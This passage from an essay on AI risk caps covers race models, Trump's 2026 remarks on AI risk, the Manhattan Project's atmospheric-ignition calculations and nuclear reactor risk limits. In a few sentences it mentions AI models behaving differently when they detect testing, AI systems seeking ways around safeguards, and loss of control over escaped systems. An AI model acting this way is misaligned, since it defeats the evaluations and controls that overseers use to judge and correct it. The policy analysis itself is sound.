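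In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that a race is, on balance, safer when everyone knows all capabilities than when each state knows only its own. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. Openness has two effects in their model, because states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and drastically cut safety. This finding is more favourable to an agreement that relies on inspections than the earlier results, which could make openness look dangerous.

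In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, so even the smallest lead decides the race. The real race is this decisive if being a few months ahead in AI brings lasting dominance, but less so if it brings only a few months' advantage. Nobody knows which is true, but those who expect dominance have more reason to worry about openness.

Secrecy can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a state overestimates its rival and therefore puts too much effort into capability. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing encourages secrecy, so participants may end up with only private information whether or not that is safer.

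### Races that unfold over time

Armstrong and colleagues model a race that is settled in a single round. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that lasts many rounds, in which two states gradually learn about a technology. In each round a state may wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it without danger, but its rival may win first.

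Enmity never lowers the risk in this model, and often raises it. Safety research can raise it too. In a worked case with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries a risk below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard may hold back, and above 20% the leader may too. Reducing the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start deploying versions they had previously thought too dangerous. Further improvements would then reduce the overall risk.

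A state that receives a better safety technique may use it to build more powerful AI instead of reducing risk, much as a driver may go faster after fitting better brakes. This is some reason to cap risk itself rather than agree to share safety techniques. Under a cap, the state could build the more powerful AI only if the total risk stayed under the limit.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues also describe cases in which a close race is safer than one with a clear leader. This differs from the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a longer lead always makes the leader safer. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance, the laggard gambles on a version it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. Similarly, a runner who is slightly behind near the finish may see cutting a corner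 as the only way to win, while runners who are level have little reason to cut it and those far behind give up.

The leader may then also hurry, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. This is the effect of *q* in the opening calculation, where a rival's recklessness made racing more attractive. Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster harms only the state responsible. Neither state then has a reason to pre-empt the other's accident, but the main results still hold because each state wants to win.

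The two models differ on whether a country should want its rival to catch up. In both, the country that is behind is the main concern, so a cap on accepted risk would have to give that country a reason to stay in the agreement. Some AI developers have already prepared for the reaction these models describe, with clauses in their safety policies that relax safeguards if a competitor proceeds without them.

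One advantage of a long race is that each side can respond to what the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a threshold that safety research gradually raises. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course if the other doesn't. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. But racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

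If governments are in a similar position, an agreement might work mainly by convincing each that the other will slow down, and would need less punishment than the single-round model implies. For this to work, each government would have to see fairly quickly how fast the other is moving. They would also have to agree that the danger is high, since a government that thinks it is low has less reason to slow down.

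Racing can make AI more dangerous even if nobody's tolerance for risk changes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that safety researchers use each generation of AI to learn how to control the next. If a race halves the time between generations, researchers have half as long to work with each one and can expect to know less about safety at every level of capability. Better AI may also speed up safety research, which would offset some of the loss. But a government that accepted a 5% risk based on last year's schedule could, without choosing to, face an 8% risk under the faster one.

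### Does a government accept the risk or disbelieve it?

All these models assume that governments know the risk and decide how much to accept. Some governments may not believe in the risk, and President Trump appeared to be an example. Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) reports that when journalists asked him on 10 September 2026 whether he had any concerns about AI leading to extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any." He was concerned about losing to China, which he said was about a year behind. Three days later in Ireland, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen".

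On 14 September he went further and called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports. If he meant this, he was accepting only a risk that he thought was close to zero. Ten days later, before his summit with Xi, he said that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

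Trump's language was milder in November. A CBS interviewer asked him whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he called the dangers manageable and said he didn't mind guardrails, but did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Even in Shenzhen on 19 November, while warning against regulation, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the risks needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

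It is hard to tell from a government's actions whether it disbelieves in a risk or tolerates it. A president who puts the risk at 0.1% and would accept 1% approves the same project as one who puts it at 8% and would accept 10%. Their decisions would differ only if something raised the first president's estimate above 1%. Trump went from publicly calling the risk a hoax to saying it needed care, while his opposition to strong regulation stayed much the same. This suggests that disbelief was not the only thing holding him back, but the evidence is slight, because "manageable" could still mean a tiny risk and presidents have other reasons to sound confident. For example, stocks slipped on the morning of the hoax post at the prospect of a slower AI buildout.

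The race may also cause some of the disbelief. Trump said that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centers. A leader who thinks caution helps a rival has a motive to doubt the evidence for caution, and that doubt may be sincere.

Disbelief in the danger does not explain everyone's behaviour. Business Standard also reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed about the danger and put it above 10% within a decade. The two seem to have held similar views of the risk, yet only Coxon left. Hubinger does not necessarily tolerate more risk, since someone may stay at a company in the hope of making its work safer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also appears to take the danger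 seriously. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

Disbelief and tolerance can also reinforce each other. A government that accepts a 10% risk but underestimates the risk by a factor of three will run a 30% risk. If several governments form their own estimates, the one with the lowest estimate will tend to go ahead first, even if the average estimate is right. Rendall and colleagues apply the term "unilateralist's curse" to this problem, in which the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everyone.

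Better evidence would help persuade a government that doubts the risk, but it would not be enough to stop one that is willing to take a large risk. A president who accepts risks of up to 10% will still approve a project after coming to believe that it has a 5% chance of disaster.

A government that thinks the risk is zero can sign a cap of 1 in 10,000 without giving anything up, certify its own projects as safe, and believe that it has complied. The cap limits such a government only if someone else estimates the risk, or if both sides agree in advance on how to estimate it. The International Law Commission's test for states similarly avoids relying on a government's own opinion, because it depends on what a properly informed observer ought to have known. With a government that disbelieves the risk, the hard negotiation would be over who estimates it, and the number in the treaty might matter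 less.

### Risk as a means of pressure

The argument for capping accepted risk treats danger as an unwanted side effect of hurrying, but a state may also create danger on purpose, as the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling showed. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he described two people tied together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since that would kill them both. But one can step onto loose gravel, where a slip could pull both over, and stay there until the other gives way.

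Even a small risk of war can be enough to make a rival concede. If the rival would lose 5 units by conceding and 1,000 in a war, a 1% chance of war carries an expected loss of 10, so it does better to concede. The state applying the pressure faces the same danger and does not want war any more than its rival does, but it wants the 1% risk because that risk produces the concession.

A racing state would gladly remove the danger if it could do so without slowing down, but a state that uses danger to pressure a rival would refuse. Such pressure also works only if the rival knows about the danger. Stafford and colleagues give the example of President Eisenhower, who authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew this raised the chance of an unintended nuclear war. He kept the decision secret, so he could not have meant it to frighten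 Moscow. He seems instead to have accepted the risk in order to fight better if war came.

Trump's statements do not fit Schelling's pattern either. A president who wanted to use the danger of AI to extract concessions would have advertised it, but Trump called it a hoax. The tactic might appeal more to a country that is behind. It could threaten to train a powerful system with few safeguards unless the leading country lifts its limits on chip sales. The threat would be believable if the country had little other chance of winning, which is also when Stafford and colleagues expect it to gamble in earnest. A pact that rewards such a country for holding back, like the one in *The IAEA Solution*, could encourage such threats, since the more reckless a country looks, the more valuable its restraint is to others.

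Severe loss of control is poorly suited to brinkmanship because a state might not be able to recall an AI system that had escaped its control, even after its rival conceded. The state would have to apply pressure earlier, for example by threatening to start a training run, and it would have to know roughly at what point it would lose control.

A state that runs a risk of disaster to put pressure on other states intends only the risk, so a prohibition on intentionally causing a disaster would not cover it. A risk cap would, since a 1% chance of disaster breaks a limit of 1 in 10,000 whatever the reason for running it. But this state would be harder to persuade to sign than one that merely races, because it would be giving up a source of bargaining power. For a state that merely races, a cap on both sides removes a danger it never wanted.

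## The atmospheric-ignition question, 1942 to 1946

In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the American atomic bomb considered whether its explosion could ignite the Earth's atmosphere and kill everyone. The surviving records and recollections mostly support the view that they had convinced themselves before the first test that ignition would not happen. They feared that Germany was working on the same weapon, so the episode can still look like an early case of a race in which people accepted some risk of ending humanity. Zhao's comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, relies on that reading.

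### From Berkeley to the first test

The question came up at Berkeley, where J. Robert Oppenheimer had gathered perhaps eight physicists. An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion would make light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. He asked what the same heat would do to air, which is mostly nitrogen, since nitrogen nuclei also release energy when they fuse. If fusion near the bomb heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion there, the reaction might spread around the world.

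Hans Bethe, who had worked out the main fusion reactions in the sun, doubted it at once. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the science writer Horgan prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled calculating whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and finding it "incredibly unlikely". Bethe thought Teller accepted this very quickly.

Oppenheimer, meanwhile, had gone to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943 and starts it at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the bomb was later built. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates it to the summer of 1942 and starts it in Berkeley. The earlier date is more likely, since Bethe also remembered 1942 and the Berkeley meetings took place that summer.

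In Bethe's telling, Oppenheimer went to alert his boss, Compton, to a terrible possibility. Wiescher writes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* that Oppenheimer went to him because Compton was the leading expert on how radiation interacts with electrons, and radiation would cool the fireball. Both reasons may be true. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton recalled in his memoir that the two men agreed that further experiments were needed.

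Bethe remembered that his calculation satisfied Oppenheimer as soon as he returned. Teller later asked Emil Konopinski, a colleague at Los Alamos, to do the work more thoroughly, and the two apparently wrote a first report in 1943. Wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame helped physicists estimate how much a fireball would cool by radiation, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which they needed to know to estimate the heating. Wiescher and Langanke write that without such measurements, the physicists could not call ignition impossible.

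Teller admitted something similar in October 1945, when he told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. But he was trying to reassure Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier test look riskier.

That test, codenamed Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Shortly beforehand, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe described the offer as a joke to relieve the tension and said his own worry was that the device would fizzle. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was stunned by how long the flash lasted and thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reproduces a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein, who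 suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the subject by 1991 and played down the concerns that remained in 1945.

The first calculations date from 1942, but the best-known write-up is a classified report dated August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, in which Teller, Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument. The gap has led later writers to get the order of events wrong. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said in a statement it published that physicists worked out why ignition was impossible only after Trinity. Another retelling, *forestalling atmospheric ignition*, wrongly places the report six months before the test. Matheny also repeats a story that Fermi put the chance of ignition as high as 10%, which is hard to reconcile with Bethe's recollection that Fermi never believed in the danger.

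### How the calculation works

A bomb would make the air around it extremely hot. Fusion in that air would heat it further, while radiation would cool it. The reaction could spread only if fusion added energy faster than radiation removed it, so the physicists compared the two rates at every temperature.

Nitrogen nuclei carry positive charges and repel each other, so they rarely fuse unless they collide at great speed. The physicists worried most about a reaction that turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and releases 17.7 million electronvolts, a large amount for a single nuclear reaction. Because nobody had measured the rate, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overestimated it. They assumed that nuclei always fused if they came close enough to touch, and in their most pessimistic version they ignored the electrical repulsion. They also assumed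 that every fusion released the full 17.7 million electronvolts. They found that neither hydrogen from steam nor fragments from earlier reactions could add much heat.

The hot region cools through its electrons, which come loose from their atoms at these temperatures. A newly formed helium nucleus shares its energy with other nuclei, which pass some of it to the electrons. An electron gives off X-rays when it swerves past a nucleus. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy out of the hot region instead of sustaining the reaction.

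The "safety factor" in the report is the rate of cooling divided by the rate of heating. It is very large at lower temperatures but falls to about 1.6 at a temperature equivalent to just over 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees. Even at that temperature, the air loses about 16 units of energy for every 10 that fusion adds, so it cools. If the true rate of fusion were half the assumed rate, the factor would be about 3.2. Wiescher and Langanke report that later measurements at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found fusion less likely than the 1946 report assumed.

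No bomb could have made the air that hot. Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at roughly a million degrees, about 100,000 times too low. The hot region would also have to be large. A helium nucleus from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air, so it would carry its energy out of a smaller ball of hot air and into the cold air around it. A ball with a radius of 57 metres contains more than 900 tonnes of air. Heating just the nuclei in it to 10 million electronvolts would take the energy of about 20 billion tonnes of TNT, or a million Trinity bombs.

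That figure assumes that all the bomb's energy goes into heating the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most about 1% would, which raises the requirement to roughly 100 million Trinity bombs. According to the summary of their report, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, a sufficient bomb would have a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In such a large ball of hot air, the X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

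Bethe also argued from the stars. The centres of ordinary stars reach about 20 million degrees and contain the same elements as air and water, yet their nuclear fuel lasts for millions or billions of years. Stars can keep burning because their radiation takes a very long time to escape, whereas a small pocket of hot air or water loses its heat almost at once. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because estimates of the temperatures inside stars depend partly on theory.

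The number 1.6 is a safety margin, not a probability. It describes the gap between the conditions a system is expected to meet and those at which it fails. If engineers build a bridge to carry 1.6 times the heaviest lorry they expect, the chance of collapse still depends on how badly they may have misjudged the lorries or the steel. A treaty that capped the probability of igniting the atmosphere therefore could not have used the 1946 result directly. Someone would first have had to judge how likely the calculation was to be wrong, and by how much.

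The report ends with some unease on that point. It acknowledges a remote possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way. It also warns that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still shake the ground and spread enough radioactivity to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor, the report calls further work "highly desirable".

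Other physicists did that work over the next three decades. According to Wellerstein, Teller asked Gregory Breit's group to redo the analysis from first principles in 1951, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. The Oak Ridge measurements began in 1952, though for security reasons nobody directly told the experimenters their purpose. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a computer calculation at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory that assumed a 375-megaton explosion and fusion rates well above the measured ones. In that calculation, the reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion.

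### Compton's figure

The best-known number in the story is the limit Compton supposedly set on the chance of igniting the atmosphere. It comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Nautilus, she wrote that Compton would go ahead only if calculations put the chance below three in a million. In Horgan's account of the same article, Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds were "slightly less" than one in three million.

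One in three million is nine times smaller than three in a million. The larger figure is also a limit on the risk, while the smaller one is an estimate of it. "Slightly less" makes most sense as a comparison with a limit, so Buck probably wrote three in a million, and the other figure is probably a slip in retelling. The "Compton constant" for AI takes its name from this story.

There are good reasons to doubt that Compton set any such limit. Nautilus notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) quotes a recollection by Compton that contains no number. Bethe said that Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's, in which case Compton would have had nothing to compare to a limit. But Bethe was speaking almost fifty years later, and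 Wiescher credits Compton with estimating the cooling himself.

After the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* revived Buck's account in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, who had died in 1962. Bethe denied that there had ever been a probability to calculate: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right that the physics could not produce a figure like three in a million. Under given conditions, air either can sustain the reaction or cannot, so a million identical tests would all have the same result. A probability could only express doubt about the physicists' reasoning. Compton may have had such doubts, but no calculation putting a number on them seems to have survived.

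His reported view of the alternative has better support. Ord quotes Compton as calling ignition the ultimate catastrophe and saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. Compton wrote this more than a decade after the event, when saying so had no consequences for him. Still, he had been in a real race against an enemy he had every reason to fear, and he said he would rather lose than accept a risk to everyone.

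Taken literally, the remark allows no risk at all. Even Buck's version, a limit of three in a million, is about 33,000 times stricter than the 10% risk that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described officials accepting over AI. But Compton never had to choose between a German victory and a risk he believed was real, because his colleagues told him there was no danger.

The choice he described also depended on what Germany would do. As Ord notes, if an atomic explosion could ignite the air, a German explosion could do it as easily as an American one. Suppose the chance that air can ignite is *p*, and Germany will certainly test a bomb if the United States does not. In the terms of the race model, testing first is worth 1 − *p* to the United States and standing aside is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*), where *e* measures how bad a German victory would be. Testing first is then better unless ignition is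 certain. Standing aside would have protected humanity only if Germany also stopped or failed.

### Who decided, and the part the race played

A handful of physicists decided whether the danger was real. Wartime secrecy prevented outsiders from checking their work, and there seems to be no evidence that they put the question to the president. Ord credits them with taking the worry seriously and having some of the best people in the world examine it. But they wanted their country to have the bomb, which may have made them too ready to accept a reassuring answer. He doubts that one nation, let alone a few scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was good enough.

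Teller had raised the alarm, so he was well placed to look for dangers his colleagues had missed. But he was in some ways an odd choice of examiner, because he was also the keenest advocate of the hydrogen bomb, which a bad result might have stopped. Ord suggests that an independent team could have worked on the problem while a "red team" built the strongest case against going ahead.

The argument became public in early 1946, thirteen years before Buck's article. The United States was then planning to test atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, at least one of them under water, and some scientists feared a chain reaction in the sea. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics but not an expert on nuclei, wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He was more worried that people would turn against science if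 they learned how flimsy the reassurances had been. The laboratory forwarded his letter to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. In an article in the *Bulletin* that same month, Bethe declared existing bombs safe "by enormous margins" but wanted a new review before the test of any improved bomb.

German leaders had heard a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue without limit, and got no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star. According to Nautilus, Germany held back from building a bomb because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war, not because of this worry. But both sides had considered that the weapon might destroy everyone, including its makers,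 and neither could safely discuss this with the other.

The race with Germany to build a bomb explains why the Americans began the project and why they worked in secret. Nautilus reports that Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had to press ahead while they examined the danger. The race is a much weaker explanation for the decision to test. Germany had abandoned its attempt to build a bomb in 1942 and surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before Trinity. The United States was still fighting Japan, however, and the project had great momentum.

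Better information about Germany might have slowed the project. Ord thinks some scientists would have stopped work had they known the German effort was over. He adds that earlier, when the Germans were still trying, such information could easily have sped it up. If Germany had known in 1942 how far the Americans had got, it would probably have expanded its own programme.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

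Bethe's "simply impossible" leaves out the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a scientific estimate gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

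Suppose the argument concludes that disaster is impossible, so the first part is zero, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% risk of disaster if it is. The second part is then 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so this risk amounts to about 23,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later.

A 1-in-1,000 chance that a careful argument is flawed is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists may make fewer errors, but a long calculation offers many chances to make one. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in one safety argument for a particle collider, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance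 of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere.

The probability of disaster if the argument were flawed is much harder to estimate. The table shows how much the added risk depends on this estimate, and its last two columns compare that risk with Compton's reported limit and with a risk cap of 1 in 10,000.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Added risk | Within 3 in a million? | Within 1 in 10,000? |
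|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | No | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | No | No |

Bethe would presumably have chosen the top row or something even safer. Even if the 1946 calculation contained a mistake, most mistakes would not have meant that the air could burn, and he could also rely on evidence from the stars. Someone who thought that physicists barely understood fusion in 1945 might choose a lower row. Both could accept every line of the calculation and still disagree about whether Trinity exceeded a given cap.

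The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test shows that able physicists can miscalculate. On 1 March 1954, American scientists expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion, but lithium-7 also contributed. Fallout spread over parts of the Marshall Islands and reached a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of its crew.

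Ord and colleagues distinguish between mistakes in a theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the arithmetic. They class Castle Bravo as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the relevant physics but left out an important reaction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller feared something similar when they mentioned a less simple way for the air to burn. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 report omitted one reaction, in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon, though this reaction could not have ignited the atmosphere.

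Ord cites Castle Bravo as a reason to doubt that the wartime physicists had managed the danger successfully. The designers of that 1954 test had spent longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion, yet they still made a serious error. He thinks a decision that could end humanity should require less than a 1% chance of such an error.

The comparison is a little unfair to the 1946 report. The Bravo designers wanted the most accurate prediction, which could be too high or too low, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had exaggerated every danger they could think of. If they had still underestimated the heating by a factor of three, an error as large as Bravo's, fusion would have outpaced cooling at the worst temperature. But heating the air to that temperature would have required at least a million times the energy of Trinity.

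Having several separate arguments reduces the risk that a flaw in one leads to a wrong conclusion. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The arguments against ignition were not fully independent, since they all relied on the same young theory of nuclear reactions, but together they still gave the physicists more protection than any one of them could alone.

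Some critics say this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way for a falling pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster. Teller, by contrast, had identified a specific mechanism that would operate only if someone exploded a bomb. Critics also object that a flawed estimate might be too high rather than too low. But an estimate of zero can only be too low, and an estimate of 1 in a billion can be too high by at most 1 in a billion.

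Extremely small estimates therefore deserve suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. An argument alone cannot justify such a number, because the chance that the argument contains a mistake is far greater.

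### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like the physicists, AI developers have an interest in finding that the dangers they assess are small, and outsiders often cannot see their evidence. A government that certified its own AI projects under a risk cap would be in the same position as the Los Alamos group. It would also have to allow for flaws in its own reasoning. Suppose the cap is 1 in 10,000 and the risk of losing control would be 10% if the safety argument were flawed. The chance of a flaw must then be at most 1 in 1,000, even if a sound argument would mean there was no risk.

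The comparison is weakest on the physics. In 1946 the theory of nuclear reactions was good enough to put an upper limit on how fast nitrogen reactions could heat the air. No theory puts an upper limit on the probability that an AI system will escape control. Tests of AI are also less reliable than measurements of nitrogen, because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Finally, the physicists could not change the properties of the air, whereas AI developers can change the risk through their own choices, which an agreement can regulate.

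The estimates also differ greatly in size. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) acknowledges that probabilities of an AI disaster depend on expert judgment, but notes that the proposed figures are "very far from tiny". The possibility of a flawed argument matters much less at that scale. In an example from Ord and colleagues, allowing for a flaw might raise an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%. Los Alamos went ahead because its physicists believed they had shown the risk to be practically nil. As far as the record shows, they never accepted a risk they thought was substantial, as a government would if it proceeded with an AI project that its own advisers thought had a 5% chance of disaster.

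A rival could also have checked the ignition calculation without visiting Los Alamos. Any good nuclear physicist could have estimated the size of a nitrogen nucleus, assumed the fastest possible fusion and compared the heat produced with the heat lost. If the United States and Germany had been able to discuss the danger, they could have settled most of the question by hand calculation. By contrast, a rival would probably need access to an AI system to check a claim about it.

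The pessimism of the 1946 report would be hard to copy for AI. In 1946 it was clear which way to exaggerate, because faster fusion was always worse and faster cooling always better. With AI, people can disagree even about which assumption is the cautious one. Ord recalls that at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, AI developers and safety experts both spoke of making "conservative" assumptions about the pace of progress. The developers meant assuming that AI would not advance faster than expected, while the safety experts meant assuming that it would.

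## Nuclear reactors: national risk limits and a treaty without one

For about fifty years, nuclear power regulators have estimated the chance of a catastrophe in numbers. The United States and Britain have published figures for the accident risk they will accept. Most countries with reactors belong to a safety treaty, but it contains no such figure. A country that shuts a reactor for repairs loses electricity and money, but it doesn't fall behind a military rival. Reactors therefore help to test whether governments will let a treaty limit the risk they accept when they have no arms race as a reason to accept more.

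### Margins and event trees

Like Konopinski, Marvin and Teller in 1946, early reactor designers exaggerated the danger in their calculations. They chose a few severe accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, assumed unfavourable conditions, and built the plant to survive with a margin. They also put several barriers between the fuel and the public, so that one could fail without releasing much radioactivity. Engineers call this defence in depth.

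A government cannot tell from fixed margins how much risk remains. The US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in 1956 that designers should reduce the probability of dangerous accidents to "an acceptable minimum", but nobody could yet calculate that probability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor regulation in the 1970s. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, officials in those early years did not directly address how safe was safe enough or quantify the risk they were accepting.

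A probabilistic risk assessment estimates that risk from the chances of the separate failures that lead to an accident. Its main tool is the event tree, in which an analyst starts with a mishap, lists the safeguards that should stop it from getting worse, and multiplies together their chances of failing. The table shows an example with invented figures for a plant with two backup diesel generators, each with a 1-in-50 chance of failing when needed.

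| Step | Chance | Yearly chance of getting this far, if the diesels fail independently | Yearly chance, if one cause can disable both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | 1 in 20 per year | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Both diesels fail | 1 in 2,500, or 1 in 96 with a shared cause | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| A steam-driven pump fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Crews restore power too late | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 96,000 |

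The bottom row gives the yearly chance that the fuel overheats in this way. A full assessment repeats the calculation for many other mishaps and adds the results. The total is the core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents that badly damage the fuel per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

The right-hand column assumes a 1-in-100 chance that whatever cut off the grid, such as a flood, also disables both diesels. That makes the accident about 26 times as likely. Buying more reliable diesels would barely help, but moving one of them to higher ground would help a great deal. Event trees are good at exposing weaknesses like this, but only if the analyst has considered events, such as floods, that can disable several systems at once.

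*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites recent proposals to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI. One difficulty is that an AI system might look for ways around its safeguards, unlike a pump, which fails by accident. The NRC faced a similar problem with saboteurs and left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk.

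### The American and British limits

The main national figures measure different things, and two that look identical are not.

| Figure | What it limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the risk from other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million per year | Early death of an average person within a mile of a plant, from a reactor accident | US policy goal since 1986 |
| 0.1% of the risk from other causes, or about 1 in 500,000 per year | Death from cancer within ten miles, from the plant's operation | US policy goal since 1986 |
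| 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Core damage, whether or not it harms anyone outside | US benchmark since 1990 |
| 1 in 10,000 per year | Death of a member of the public | British guidance: a higher risk is unacceptable |
| 1 in 1 million per year | Death of a member of the public | British guidance: a lower risk is broadly acceptable |

The NRC set the American goals in response to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after which a presidential commission urged it to explain its safety objectives better. The NRC included the core-damage figure in a trial policy in 1983, dropped it from the final policy in 1986, and brought it back in 1990 as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark".

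Another multiplication connects the benchmark to the goal for early deaths. If a core is damaged once in 10,000 reactor-years, the containment building fails in one such accident in ten, and each such failure gives an average neighbour a 1-in-20 chance of dying, that neighbour's risk is 1 in 2 million per year.

None of the American figures is a legal limit. The NRC has noted that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation", and in 1990 the commissioners decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to use as licensing standards. The law requires "adequate protection" of the public, which Congress never defined. The NRC presumes that a plant provides this protection if it follows the rules, so a plant could follow them all and still have an estimated core-damage frequency of 1 in 5,000.

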